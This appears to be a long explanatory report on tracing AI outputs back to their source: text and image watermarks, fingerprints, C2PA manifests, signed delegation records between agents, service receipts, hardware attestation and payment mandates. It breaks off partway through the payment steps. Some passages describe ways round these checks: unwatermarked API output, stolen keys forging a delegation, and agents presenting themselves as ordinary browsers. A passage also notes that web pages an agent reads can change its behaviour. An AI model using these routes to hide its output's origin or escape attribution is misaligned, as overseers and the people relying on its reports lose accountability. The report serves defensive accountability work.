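| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Flags that are right if 1 in 10 texts is marked | Flags that are right if 1 in 100 is marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 90% | 45% |
| 17% | 1% | 65% | 15% |
| 89% | 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

Editing makes flags both rarer and less reliable, because the detector catches less of the marked text but raises just as many false alarms. The absence of a flag also becomes almost useless as evidence. If a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the text was marked, the absence of a flag lowers that chance only to about 46%.

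A stricter threshold helps far more than it might seem to, especially when marked text is rare, but it also makes the detector miss more short and edited passages. The real false-positive rate also has to match the advertised one. Sander and colleagues found that no theoretical formula is exact in practice, so they set their thresholds by running 10,000 unmarked answers through each detector with ten different keys. A university or employer that intends to accuse someone based on a flag should ask for that kind of evidence, preferably from the type of writing it plans to check. In the interview with Fan, Li advised treating a watermark as a lead for further checking.

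### Which text carries a mark, and who can look for it

The main providers differ in where they turn the watermark on. Anthropic decided to watermark text from new Claude models worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. It also decided to add the watermark to older models over the following months. OpenAI chose to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex by default only in the European Union, starting in the weeks after 5 October 2026. Developers using OpenAI's API can turn the watermark on for some models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

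That last choice matters for agents because many companies build theirs on a provider's programming interface. If the heat pump agent runs on an OpenAI model this way, its report has a watermark only if the deployer asked for one. A deployer who would rather not disclose the use of AI can avoid the watermark by not requesting it, instead of having to remove it later.

Checking text for a watermark is more restricted than adding one. Only someone with the provider's key can run the full test, so the client may have to ask several companies about the same three paragraphs. In August 2026 Anthropic promised a detection service for developers. OpenAI limited its detector at launch to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection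 as "early technologies with significant limitations". OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let outsiders test the method without giving them the secret key.

Meta's TextSeal2 offers a partial way round this. It combines two keys, and the provider can publish one so that anyone can run a weaker test. In Sander and colleagues' trials, a test using only the public key detected the mark in 67% of 200-token answers but only 27% of 100-token ones. The study did not examine other uses of a published key, such as imitating the mark.

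## Can a mark in an image or recording lead back to a lost manifest?

The colleague's screenshot of the heat pump chart has no manifest, but the agent's software may have stored a second copy of the manifest online. The client could find that copy using a watermark hidden in the picture's pixels or a fingerprint computed from what the picture looks like. C2PA calls both soft bindings.

### How a mark gets into pixels or sound

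Many current image watermarks rely on two neural networks trained together. The encoder takes a finished picture and a string of bits, and encodes the bits as tiny changes to the pixels. The decoder has to recover the bits from the changed picture alone. During training, software compresses, crops or recolours the picture before it reaches the decoder, so the encoder learns to make changes that survive these edits. Limiting how much the marked picture can differ from the original keeps the changes hard to see. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes this design for the image version of SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any of its image models.

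A mark should be invisible, hold plenty of data and survive changes to the image, but improving one of these usually makes another worse. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) measured this trade-off for openly available watermarks on 85 images. The table shows results after ordinary JPEG compression. The visible error estimates how noticeable the mark is when a viewer flips between the marked and unmarked images, and lower is better.

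| Watermark | Bits | Visible error | Bits read correctly | Messages read without any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal, half strength | 256 | 0.016 | 90.7% | 2.4% |
| PixelSeal, default strength | 256 | 0.030 | 99.8% | 76.5% |
| PixelSeal, double strength | 256 | 0.051 | 99.9% | 87.1% |
| ChunkySeal | 1,024 | 0.048 | 93.4% | 3.5% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 0.040 | 99.9% | 100% |

At PixelSeal's default strength, about one bit in 500 is wrong, yet nearly a quarter of messages contain an error. Adobe's TrustMark does better because it uses 35 of its 100 bits for error correction. Another four bits record the version, leaving 61 for an identifier, enough for about two quintillion different values.

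Charts are hard to mark. Gowal and colleagues say a mark tends to be visible or fragile in images such as logos with a few flat colours, sparse drawings and nearly uniform images, and they suggest leaving some of these unmarked. A bar chart on a white background is similar to these images, so a mark may perform worse on it than in tests on photographs.

In a recording, the encoder adds a quiet signal to the sound, and the signal's frequencies can determine whether it survives later processing. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested two versions of AudioSeal, an open watermark from Meta. The base version puts most of its signal below 2 kHz, and the streaming version between about 4 and 6 kHz. After conversion to telephone quality, which removes everything above 4 kHz, the decoder still read 99.9% of the base version's bits but did no better than guessing on the streaming version.

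SynthID marks a video's frames and soundtrack separately. Google's checker can therefore find a mark in ten seconds of the audio and none in the frames, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026).

### A provider's mark or an identifier

To lead back to a lost manifest, a mark has to contain an identifier that belongs to one file. A mark that only shows that a picture was made with a provider's tools can be the same in every picture. SynthID's decoder produces a detection score, for whether a mark is present, and a payload, the bits inside the mark. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, can hold 136 bits. But Gowal and colleagues also describe using the payload to tell apart the customers of a shared watermarking service, so a mark with a payload doesn't necessarily identify a particular picture.

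The payload is also more fragile than the mark. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration, allowing one false positive in a thousand. With every alteration at its strongest setting, the decoder detected 99.7% of marks. After the hardest group, which combined several alterations, it detected 98.1%, compared with 56% for the best rival. But in that group it read only 89.5% of the payload bits correctly, making about 14 errors in 136 bits. A provider would need substantial error correction to recover an identifier from such a picture. These are the developer's own results, and the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues doesn't test SynthID-O because it covers only openly available watermarks.

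OpenAI has used manifests in images since 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, through a partnership with Google. In July it extended SynthID to supported audio and let developers run its checks through an API. OpenAI says the manifest carries the detail and the watermark preserves a signal when the manifest is lost. The watermark indicates that OpenAI's systems encoded the image. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a way to use the watermark to find a stored manifest, so a client with a screenshot could learn that the picture came from OpenAI but not recover the generation time or the edit history.

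*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that a manifest and a watermark work best together when the watermark reconnects the file to the manifest's fuller record instead of repeating the same claim.

### Recovering the manifest

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* explains how that reconnection works. For the chart, the steps would be:

1. The agent's software embeds a watermark containing a short identifier and an indication of where to look it up.
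2. It computes a fingerprint of the marked chart.
3. It adds the identifier and the fingerprint to the manifest and signs it. One copy goes into the file and another into an online registry.
4. The colleague takes a screenshot, which loses the copy in the file.
5. The client's checker reads the identifier from the pixels of the screenshot.
6. It fetches the matching manifest from the registry.
7. It computes a fingerprint of the screenshot and compares it with the one in the manifest. A mismatch suggests that the checker misread the identifier or that somebody copied the watermark from another picture.
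8. It verifies the signature on the manifest.

The software has to add the watermark before it computes the hash, because marking changes the pixels and an earlier hash would no longer match. The order also matters for some fingerprints. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that 62% of watermarked images no longer matched their originals when compared using the ISCC image code, a standard fingerprint, while 0.3% failed to match using PDQ, a fingerprint from Meta.

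The client now has the agent's original manifest, with whatever it records about the tool, the time and the use of AI. But the screenshot fails the hard binding check, because its bytes differ from the original file's. The match shows which chart the screenshot resembles, but not whether someone changed a figure before the screenshot was taken. This is why C2PA's rules forbid using a soft binding in place of a hard one.

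Two recordings can also end up with the same identifier if identifiers are short. AudioSeal carries 16 bits, enough for 65,536 different numbers, so a registry with more recordings than that would have to reuse some. Kazempourradi and colleagues assigned the numbers at random, and two of their 200 recordings received the same one.

A decoder can also report an identifier that isn't there. In 6% to 15% of unmarked images, depending on the decoder variant, TrustMark found a "valid" mark in at least one version of the image, because error correction can turn random bits into an acceptable message. Looking up the number should expose nearly all of these mistakes, since a random 61-bit number is very unlikely to be in the registry. A checker that reports a watermark without looking up the number won't catch them.

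### Compression, cropping and screenshots

Most of the watermarks that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested survived compression, resizing, blur and changes in brightness well. Cropping did much more damage. When a crop kept half the width and half the height, a quarter of the picture, the decoders for TrustMark and Video Seal did no better than guessing. PixelSeal, at slightly below its default strength, kept 83% of its bits. The Watermark Anything Model, which detects the mark in each part of the picture separately, kept 96%, but its mark holds only 32 bits.

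Kazempourradi and colleagues simulated a screenshot by pasting the picture into an image of a screen, and neither TrustMark nor the fingerprint they paired with it survived. The colleague who captures only the chart alters it less, in a way closer to resizing and recompressing it. A client who receives a picture of a whole screen may get a better result by cropping it to the chart before checking. OpenAI expects watermarks to survive screenshots better than metadata does, but its announcement gives no figures.

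Marks in audio survive compression well but other changes badly. After MP3 compression at a common setting, the decoder recovered the whole AudioSeal identifier from 98% of recordings. In a harsher test that included background noise, short excerpts and changes of speed, it recovered the identifier from only 24% of them. All these tests used routine processing. Deliberate attempts to remove a mark are considerably more effective, as a later section reports.

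### Why fingerprints confuse similar images

A fingerprint can help when the watermark is unreadable or was never there. PDQ, a fingerprinting method, shrinks a picture to a small grid of grey squares and summarises the broad pattern of light and dark in 256 bits. Two pictures match if few of those bits differ. Newer methods use a neural network to turn each picture into a list of several hundred or more numbers, then compare the lists.

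Kazempourradi and colleagues searched for altered copies of 2,000 product photographs in a registry of nearly 99,000 images. They set each fingerprint's matching threshold to allow about one false match in ten million comparisons. The best fingerprint found 75.5% of the copies, but its training data was licensed only for non-commercial use. The best one without that restriction found 65%, and PDQ found 49.5%. PDQ failed on every picture cropped to 70% of each side, while one of the neural fingerprints still ranked the right original first 98% of the time.

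False matches become more common as the registry grows. If a registry holds N images and each comparison has a probability p of a false match, a search for an unregistered picture produces N × p false matches on average. If p is one in ten million, a registry of ten million images would return about one false match per search. Reducing that to one false match per hundred searches would require a p of one in a billion, which is lower than the benchmark could measure.

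Near-copies cause more trouble. The product catalogue contained the same artwork on cases for different phones, and the same ring with a different stone. When the researchers treated these as separate items, they had to set the thresholds so strictly that they found less than a quarter of the altered copies with every fingerprint they compared. A second check on matching details didn't solve the problem, because near-copies share most of their details.

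The agent's script draws a new chart every month from the same template, so the June and July charts may differ only in the date and the height of a few bars. A fingerprint search of the registry could therefore return the wrong month's manifest. A watermark could tell the charts apart, since each chart's could hold a different identifier.

A matching fingerprint also can't show that the chart is unaltered. One neural fingerprint still matched 99% of images after an edit to 1% of their area, and raising a single bar in the chart might change no more than that. If the registry also keeps the original picture, the client can compare the two directly. In the benchmark's tests, replaced text was the easiest kind of edit to locate this way.

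Using both a watermark and a fingerprint helps only a little, because they often fail on the same images, such as those with large crops or rotations. When both were tested on the same altered images, the TrustMark watermark gave the right identifier for 62%, a neural fingerprint found 61%, and at least one of the two worked for 69%.

### What Microsoft counts as high confidence

Since any of these methods can fail, a checker has to decide which results to show. In a Microsoft study, Young and colleagues list 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, and rate each one. They assume that a secure online service creates and signs the file, applies all three methods, and links every watermark identifier and fingerprint to a stored manifest. They reason through the possibilities and do not test real files.

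Young and colleagues use "high-confidence validation" to mean confirming that the file is the one the signer signed and that the signed statements have not changed. Only 20 combinations qualify. In 16 of them, the file still has a manifest whose hash matches. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. The count doesn't measure how often each case occurs. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no provenance until more companies adopt C2PA.

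Applied to the heat pump chart, their ratings look like this:

| What the client receives | What the checker finds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | Attached manifest, hash matches | High |
| The same file with only its manifest removed | Watermark leads to a manifest, hash matches | High |
| A screenshot with a readable watermark | Watermark leads to a manifest, hash doesn't match | Low |
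| A screenshot with an unreadable watermark | Fingerprint leads to a manifest, hash doesn't match | Lowest |

The watermark therefore gets a high rating only when someone has removed the manifest but left everything covered by the hash unchanged. A website that recompresses its uploads would already have changed too much. Young and colleagues favour linking a signed manifest to a watermark because the watermark can lead back to the lost manifest and the hash can then show whether the file is the same, which a watermark alone can't do.

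They reject fingerprints for public verdicts because of false matches, the need for human review, and cost. Reviewers need stored pictures as well as fingerprints, and replacing an outdated fingerprint method may mean abandoning the existing database. They still recommend fingerprints to investigators who have time to examine each match.

The ratings seem too strict in one case. If the watermark detector is unavailable and a fingerprint leads to a manifest whose hash matches the file exactly, the result still gets the study's lowest rating and is flagged for human review. An exact hash match should rule out a lookalike, however the checker found the manifest.

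Young and colleagues suggest that public checkers consider showing only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals to investigators. A checker that followed this advice would not report the chart's manifest to a client with a screenshot, even if it had found the right one. That protects the client from trusting an altered chart, but it also withholds the recovered history in one of the most common cases. OpenAI's checker reports a watermark even when it finds no manifest, which is easier to justify because the result indicates only that the content came from OpenAI. Signals can also conflict. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a valid manifest may attribute an AI-generated picture to a human.

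### Registries, detectors and privacy

A lost manifest can be recovered only while the registry that stores it still works. In ten of Microsoft's 60 combinations, the watermark is readable but has no matching stored manifest, and the file has no valid manifest either. All ten get the lowest rating or no verdict. If the company that runs the agent's registry closes, the identifier in the chart will no longer lead to a manifest.

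The client also has to know where to look. C2PA has defined a standard way to query a registry, but in September 2026 its list of approved soft bindings contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints. The client can't tell from a screenshot which of the 44 watermarks it might contain. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* describes searching across several providers as a future extension, and Young and colleagues call for research into whether registries should be centralised. Providers must also support old marks. They can improve a decoder at any time, but Gowal and colleagues note that they can't change the marks in pictures already in circulation.

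Anyone can check a manifest's signature, but access to watermark detectors varies. TrustMark is open source, so the client could run its decoder at home. In October 2025 Google offered its SynthID image checker only to trusted testers, although it has since added checks to its Gemini app. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before they open a detector to everyone, because attackers can learn from its results. Two copies of the same decoder may also give different results. Kazempourradi and colleagues got slightly different bits from 2 of 13 files on different computers, which converted the colours differently. One or two wrong bits would spoil an identifier that has no error correction.

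Lookups can also show a registry's operator which pictures people are checking, and when. The stored fingerprints can reveal something about the pictures themselves. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a network to rebuild small thumbnails from neural fingerprints, and the results often showed the colours, layout and type of object. Matching the thumbnails against 5,000 images found the right original in up to 1.9% of cases, about 95 times the rate expected by chance. A secret key can prevent this as long as it stays secret.

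The stored manifest may be more sensitive than the picture. If the agent's software recorded the analyst's prompt, anyone with a screenshot of the chart could find that prompt through a public registry. The Content Authenticity Initiative accepts that some people, such as photojournalists concerned about privacy, may prefer to store nothing online. They would then have to keep the manifest attached at every step from the camera to the publisher.

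## Can an output be tied to a particular agent and to whoever delegated the task?

Anthropic now lets regulators, fact-checkers and some other organisations test text for Claude's watermark. Suppose one of them tests the three pasted paragraphs for the client and finds that Claude probably wrote them. The watermark doesn't identify the user or organisation, so any company that uses Claude could still be the source. Anthropic says the watermark also doesn't change who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it.

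If the heat pump figures are wrong, responsibility will usually depend on which agent produced them, which deployer ran it and who asked for the report. Many deployers would struggle to work this out from their own systems. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret codes programs use to log in to a service. When several agents share a key, the service's access log shows the key but not which agent used it.

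Signed records can fill this gap. The proposals differ mainly in who signs them: the deployer, the service that receives the agent's work, or a chip in the computer.

### What the deployer signs

In Liu and Yu's design, the deployer's runtime (the program that runs the agent) signs a record of where the text came from. The language model never holds the key and cannot fill in the signed fields, so an attacker who takes over the model cannot make it sign a false record.

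Each record names the deployer and the particular running copy of the agent, gives a creation and an expiry time, and contains a hash of the output. It includes a nonce, a random number used only once, which helps a checker notice when someone reuses an old record. It points to its parent, the record of the agent that delegated the task, and states how many ancestors the history should contain. If someone leaves one out, the count won't match. Deployers can also add policy fields.

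To verify the report, the client's software looks up the deployer's public key in a registry of approved deployers, then checks the signature, dates and hash much as a validator does for a manifest. This assumes that the runtime signs what it released, but a dishonest deployer could send the client one report and sign the hash of another.

### A stolen key and a false parent

Suppose the analyst's company has its agent delegate the collection of sales figures to a data supplier's agent. The company is the parent deployer and the supplier is the child. If the figures turn out to be invented, an investigator will want to know whether the company commissioned them. Liu and Yu compare three ways of recording the delegation.

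In a linked list, the supplier's record contains a hash of the company's record, and the supplier signs the whole record. If anyone later changes the company's record, or removes a record from the middle of the history, a hash further along will no longer match.

The Merkle variant hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single "root" hash represents the entire history. This lets someone prove that a record belongs to the history without showing all of it. The supplier is still the only party that signs the link.

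In the co-signed version, both deployers sign the link. Their signatures cover a hash of the company's record and every field of the supplier's record, including its output hash.

If a thief steals the supplier's private key, they can invent figures and try to pass them off as work the company commissioned. The thief computes the hash of any company record they have seen, puts it in a new record and signs that record with the stolen key. The linked list passes the check because the hash is correct and the signature is valid. The Merkle variant also passes, because the thief can recompute the root and neither format requires the company's agreement. The co-signed version fails because the thief cannot produce the company's signature.

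Liu and Yu prove that, to defeat the co-signed version, a thief with only the child's key would have to forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash, both of which are practically impossible. The table shows how far that protection extends.

| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list | Merkle variant | Co-signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's | Claim that the company commissioned false figures | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
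| Supplier's | Rewrite a run of the supplier's own records | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Company's | Change its record after the supplier has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Both | Invent a delegation between the two | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The extra signature requires the company to have a signing service online whenever a task crosses to another deployer, and the delegation fails if the service refuses or doesn't answer. A linked list is probably enough within a single company, since the same deployer controls both ends of each link. The company's signature shows only that it authorised the link, not that it checked the supplier's figures.

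### What the tests measured

Liu and Yu first gave their checking software 27,000 doctored histories, with records removed, altered or moved from one history to another, and it rejected all of them. The test is a good way to find programming mistakes, but it covers only the kinds of tampering they chose to include.

They then tested a small delegation on a laptop, with separate programs for the parent deployer, the child deployer and a tool server. The child agent called the tool, and a language model on the same laptop wrote the output. All 30 tasks with co-signed records passed every check, while a record made with only the child's key failed. The tasks took 813 ms on average, compared with 771 ms without any evidence. Most of that time, 681 ms, was spent generating the text.

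The 42 ms difference is only a rough measure of the overhead. Tasks using the linked list took even longer, at 826 ms, although the list needs fewer signatures. Timed separately, producing the co-signed record took about 12 ms and checking it took about 17 ms.

In a second test, on three Amazon cloud servers in separate zones, all 1,000 co-signed paths passed verification. Issuing the evidence took 3.7 ms on average and a complete check took 5.0 ms. These times exclude encrypted connections, a key-management service and the language model. The system also rejected a reused record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key.

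Neither test involved independent companies. The prototype also has no procedure for routinely replacing keys, no way for different checkers to share a list of used nonces, and no protection for the order of passages in streamed text. The computation required looks small enough to ignore for most agent tasks. It is less clear that competing companies would agree on a registry and keep signing services running for each other's agents.

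### From the deployer to the person who asked

Liu and Yu's records connect deployers, so they don't show that the analyst asked for the report. Online services usually handle a person's permission with an access token, a temporary digital pass. Some agents reuse the person's token, so the service can't tell the agent from the person. Otsuka and colleagues describe an "on-behalf-of" scheme from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, in which the agent exchanges that token for a new one that names the person and the agent separately.

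This works for one delegation. But if the analyst's agent delegates to a second agent, which delegates to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the task back to the analyst. Each step is supposed to narrow the permissions, but services have no common vocabulary for comparing what was allowed at one step with what the next agent requests.

Payment systems have gone further. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records a user's approval as a signed mandate and uses a hash to tie it to the transaction's contents. A shopper can see the item and the price before agreeing, but a report is harder to approve this way because it doesn't exist yet when the analyst asks for it. A signature at that point could cover only the request.

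### Receipts from the other side

A deployer's signature on its own log is weak evidence when the deployer is under suspicion. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that such logs are self-reports and proposes that the services an agent contacts sign records of its actions instead. For example, when the heat pump agent submits its script, the website that hosts the code would sign a receipt containing the time, the type of action, the result, and hashes of what it received and returned. It would then encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, and add it to a public log that nobody can rewrite without detection.

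An attacker who controls both the agent and the deployer's computers cannot forge such a receipt without the service's key. In Figuera's timings, creating one took about 0.45 ms of processing and checking it about 0.28 ms, not counting the time to send it to a public log.

The owner can't be sure of having every receipt, though. An agent that contacts no service leaves no receipts, and a log operator could return ten valid receipts when twenty exist. A service could also conspire with the deployer to sign something false. Encryption hides a receipt's contents from outsiders, but they can still see which service signed it. The bigger obstacle is that services gain little from signing receipts, and Figuera reports that none had adopted the system in 2026.

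Receipts wouldn't help much with the email either. The analyst copied the paragraphs by hand, so the agent made no call that the email service could sign for. Receipts are better suited to actions an agent takes directly, such as submitting code or placing an order.

### What hardware can vouch for

Even an honest signed record relies on the deployer's software to record which model ran. Hardware attestation adds evidence from a layer below that software. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, stores hashes of the programs that a machine loads as it starts. The TPM can sign these hashes, and a separate verifier compares them with those expected for an approved setup. If the deployer has replaced an approved program, the hashes differ.

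*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) combines a chip's signed statement about the machine's state with a signed record of the agent's actions. The chip's statement includes a hash of the recorded outcome and a fresh nonce from the verifier, which ties that outcome to the machine's state at about that time.

Sokolov tested the idea on one workstation, using software that imitates a TPM. The test used a made-up value in place of the model's hash, an artificial agent record, and a minimal verifier program. The verifier accepted a correct, fresh statement. It reported a mismatch when the model value changed, flagged an old statement as expired, and rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine statement. This shows that the pieces can work together, but the test involved no real chip or model, so it is not evidence that the protection would hold on actual hardware.

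A working version would still require trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the verifier. The deployer would also have to set up the chip to measure the model along with everything else it measures, and Sokolov notes that not every deployment does this. Deployers that rent a model over the internet would need the provider to supply the attestation, because the model runs on the provider's machines. An outsider cannot confirm the result by running the model again, because random sampling would normally produce a different report.

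### Identifiers for agents that can be copied

An agent also needs a name that others can check. Staufer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, only seven of 30 agents published stable names and network addresses that websites could recognise, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six of the 30 presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

Agents have some reason not to identify themselves. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that a program that declared itself an AI agent lost access to between a fifth and a quarter of the sites that served it when it identified itself as a browser. Sites were more lenient with Anthropic's own web fetcher. Signed requests would let smaller operators prove who they are as well. But they wouldn't prove that an AI took part, because an ordinary script can use an agent's key, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

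*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) favours decentralised identifiers. The holder creates one from a public key, without a central registrar, and proves control of it with the matching private key. Other parties can then issue signed credentials about the holder. For instance, a deployer could certify that an agent may buy market data on its behalf until Friday. The paper argues that central registration suits agents badly because software can copy and retire them at machine speed, across platforms that don't trust one another.

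Easy registration also helps attackers. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can obtain valid identifiers at almost no cost, and they rely on credentials that link each agent to a responsible person. Liu and Yu restrict their registry to approved deployers because a checker can't distinguish a legitimate deployer from an impostor if anyone can enrol. An identifier can show that two reports came from holders of the same key, but the client still needs someone trustworthy to confirm who owns that key.

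A further difficulty is that if someone copies an agent along with its key, both copies have the same identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to put a hash of the model in the identifier's public document, so that changing the model invalidates the identity. Ramil and colleagues object that this hash is only a description that an outside issuer vouches for, and they would also compare the agent's behaviour with its declared model. But Otsuka and colleagues reject behaviour as a sign of identity, because the same agent can respond differently to the same request. Behaviour over many tasks might expose a crude swap of one model for another, but it is unlikely to show which agent wrote a single report.

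### Build records for agent-written code

Software developers already sign much of what they publish. The main registry for Java packages requires a signature on every file, and the one for JavaScript supports signatures too, according to Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025), in *AgentHub*. Three tools extend this to how software gets built:

- in-toto checks signed evidence from each step against a plan that the project fixed in advance.
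- SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of assurance for a build, and a standard way to publish a signed summary of the checks that a package has passed.
- Sigstore runs a public log, Rekor, where anyone can look up signing records.

If the company packages its heat pump script, these tools could connect the package to the system that built it and the commit it started from. They would not by themselves show that an agent wrote the code. If the commit has lost its label, an investigator who follows even a perfect build record will find what appears to be a person's work.

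Liu and Yu consider in-toto a poor fit for agents that decide during a task which other agents to involve, because in-toto requires the plan to be set beforehand. This matters less for a coding agent that always works at the same point in a company's process, such as one that proposes changes for a person to review.

The same methods can cover the agent itself. Pautsch and colleagues built a prototype registry that lists agents by version and logs when one is deprecated or revoked. If the report's signed record named the agent's version, the client could check whether that version had since been deprecated or revoked.

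### One changed byte

A matching hash is much stronger evidence than a watermark. Watermark detectors can produce false positives, but the chance that an unrelated report has the same SHA-256 hash, the kind Liu and Yu use, is effectively zero. However, ordinary handling can break the match. An email program may replace straight quotation marks with curly ones, and a developer's editor may remove spaces at the ends of lines.

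Signing smaller pieces would help only in some cases. Liu and Yu's format has labels for records that cover one conversation turn or a set number of tokens, but the prototype doesn't enforce them. Even if it did, the client's three paragraphs would have to match a signed piece exactly.

The client also has to find the record, which isn't copied along with the text. Figuera's log uses a hash of the agent's access token as its lookup key, which a client with only the text doesn't have. Claude's text watermark can't help either, because it contains no identifier to look up.

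The record can still help once the client suspects a particular deployer. If the deployer kept a copy of the report, an investigator can verify that copy against the signature and compare it with the email by eye. The signature would prove what the agent released, but the investigator would have to judge whether the pasted paragraphs came from the report.

### Should the record name a person?

A record that names the analyst makes it easier to find out who asked for a misleading report, but it would also help a government find the author of a report that criticises it. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how this concern changed the C2PA standard. In January 2024, C2PA removed statements about "identified humans" from its core specification. A separate group now defines how people can attach a verified identity to a file, using evidence such as a driving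 licence or a social media account.

People who use that option still face risks, and sometimes people who don't use it do too. In its own assessment of harms, quoted by the World Privacy Forum, C2PA warns that states could issue signing certificates to their citizens and use them to suppress speech or persecute journalists. An election specialist who tested the standard also warned that the metadata can identify a particular phone and, through it, the owner.

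Supporters of the standard can reply that nobody has to sign with a real name. Under an earlier version of C2PA's specification, the signer can be anonymous, use a pseudonym, or be a device or service instead of a person. In its guidance, C2PA also asks toolmakers to let creators choose whether to include personal details, and later editors can redact some of those details.

Each of these protections has limits. C2PA cannot force toolmakers to follow its guidance. Redaction doesn't cover everything, and the deleted details may survive elsewhere. If someone uses one pseudonym for years, others can connect their files, and a single slip can then identify the author of all of them. Using a new pseudonym for each file avoids this, but readers can no longer tell whether two files came from the same source.

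With agents, the dispute is partly about access to websites. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents should have to identify themselves and whoever authorised them, because a site otherwise can't distinguish a legitimate assistant from an unauthorised scraper. It acknowledges that this conflicts with the privacy of people who are entitled to read a page anonymously and send an agent to do it for them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests a compromise in which the request names the agent but lists the user as anonymous, and a token links the request to the user's existing account without revealing their identity.

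A similar compromise would suit the market report. The signed record could name the deployer, which would keep the analyst's name in its own logs and disclose it to a court or auditor if necessary. The client would know which company to hold responsible, and the analyst's name wouldn't appear in every copy. This protects employees of large organisations better than a freelancer who runs an agent alone, because the freelancer is the deployer named in the record.

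## Can an output be tied to the agent's goals and policies?

A signed record can show the client which company's agent released the heat pump report. If the report favours one manufacturer, the client will also want to know whether the analyst asked for that, the agent broke a rule, or something the agent read changed what it did. Those questions involve four claims that are easy to confuse, and signatures help establish some of them far more than others.

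| Claim | What someone can sign | What an investigator has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asked for a neutral survey | The request, or a hash of it | Whether the agent received other instructions too |
| A ban on using confidential client data was in force | The policy's version and hash | Whether anything enforced the ban |
| The agent obeyed the ban | Logs of the files it opened, and an auditor's finding | Whether the logs are complete and the auditor is right |
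| The agent was trying to write a neutral survey | Only the agent's own account of its goal | The goal itself |

The deployer's software could sign the agent's account of its goal like any other output, but the signature would show only that the agent produced those words. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that provenance can show where an agent came from and how someone built it, but not why it acts as it does. An investigator has to infer the goal from behaviour, for example by running the task many times with and without a suspicious web page to see whether the recommendation changes. This test gives a likelihood at best and requires a saved copy of the page.

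### Recording instructions, permissions and tool calls

An agent's standing instructions are in its system prompt, which the deployer gives the model before any task begins. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a hash of this prompt is one of the usual ways to identify an agent. If the report's signed record includes the hash, an investigator can later check the deployer's copy of the prompt against it. The same method works for a policy document. The deployer can keep both texts private but has to store exact copies, because nobody can recover a text from its hash.

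Besides the system prompt, the model reads the analyst's request, earlier messages and web pages, which can all change what the agent does without changing the prompt's hash. Likewise, the optional policy fields in Liu and Yu's signed records don't show that an output complied with the policy.

A permission grant records what the agent was allowed to do, such as reading the sales database until Friday. If the database enforces the grant, the agent could not have used that grant to change the figures. The grant doesn't show whether the agent had a good reason to read them.

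Logs of tool calls come closest to showing what the agent did. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software and data. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an MCP call has no verifiable link to the consent or policy decision behind it, and that the calls are scattered across separate logs. An investigator might find that the analyst approved something at 10:12 and that the agent opened a client's file at 10:14, but have no proof that the approval covered that file.

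### Following a purchase through AP2

Payments are the most developed case of tying an agent's actions to a person's instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) began in 2025 with separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, dates from April 2026 and defines two mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay. Each can be "open", setting limits in advance for when the user is away, or "closed", authorising a specific purchase. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly.

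AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a pair of gold trainers that cost $199. If the user is away, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent turns the user's request into draft open mandates. The sample Checkout Mandate permits one pair of the trainers, in women's size 9, from one merchant, within one hour.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the drafts to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so that other agents can't use them.
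3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the details of the checkout, including the price.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, which ties the payment to these trainers.
5. The company that supplies the payment details checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a token. The merchant checks the items and the seller.
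6. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, each with a hash of the closed mandate it answers.

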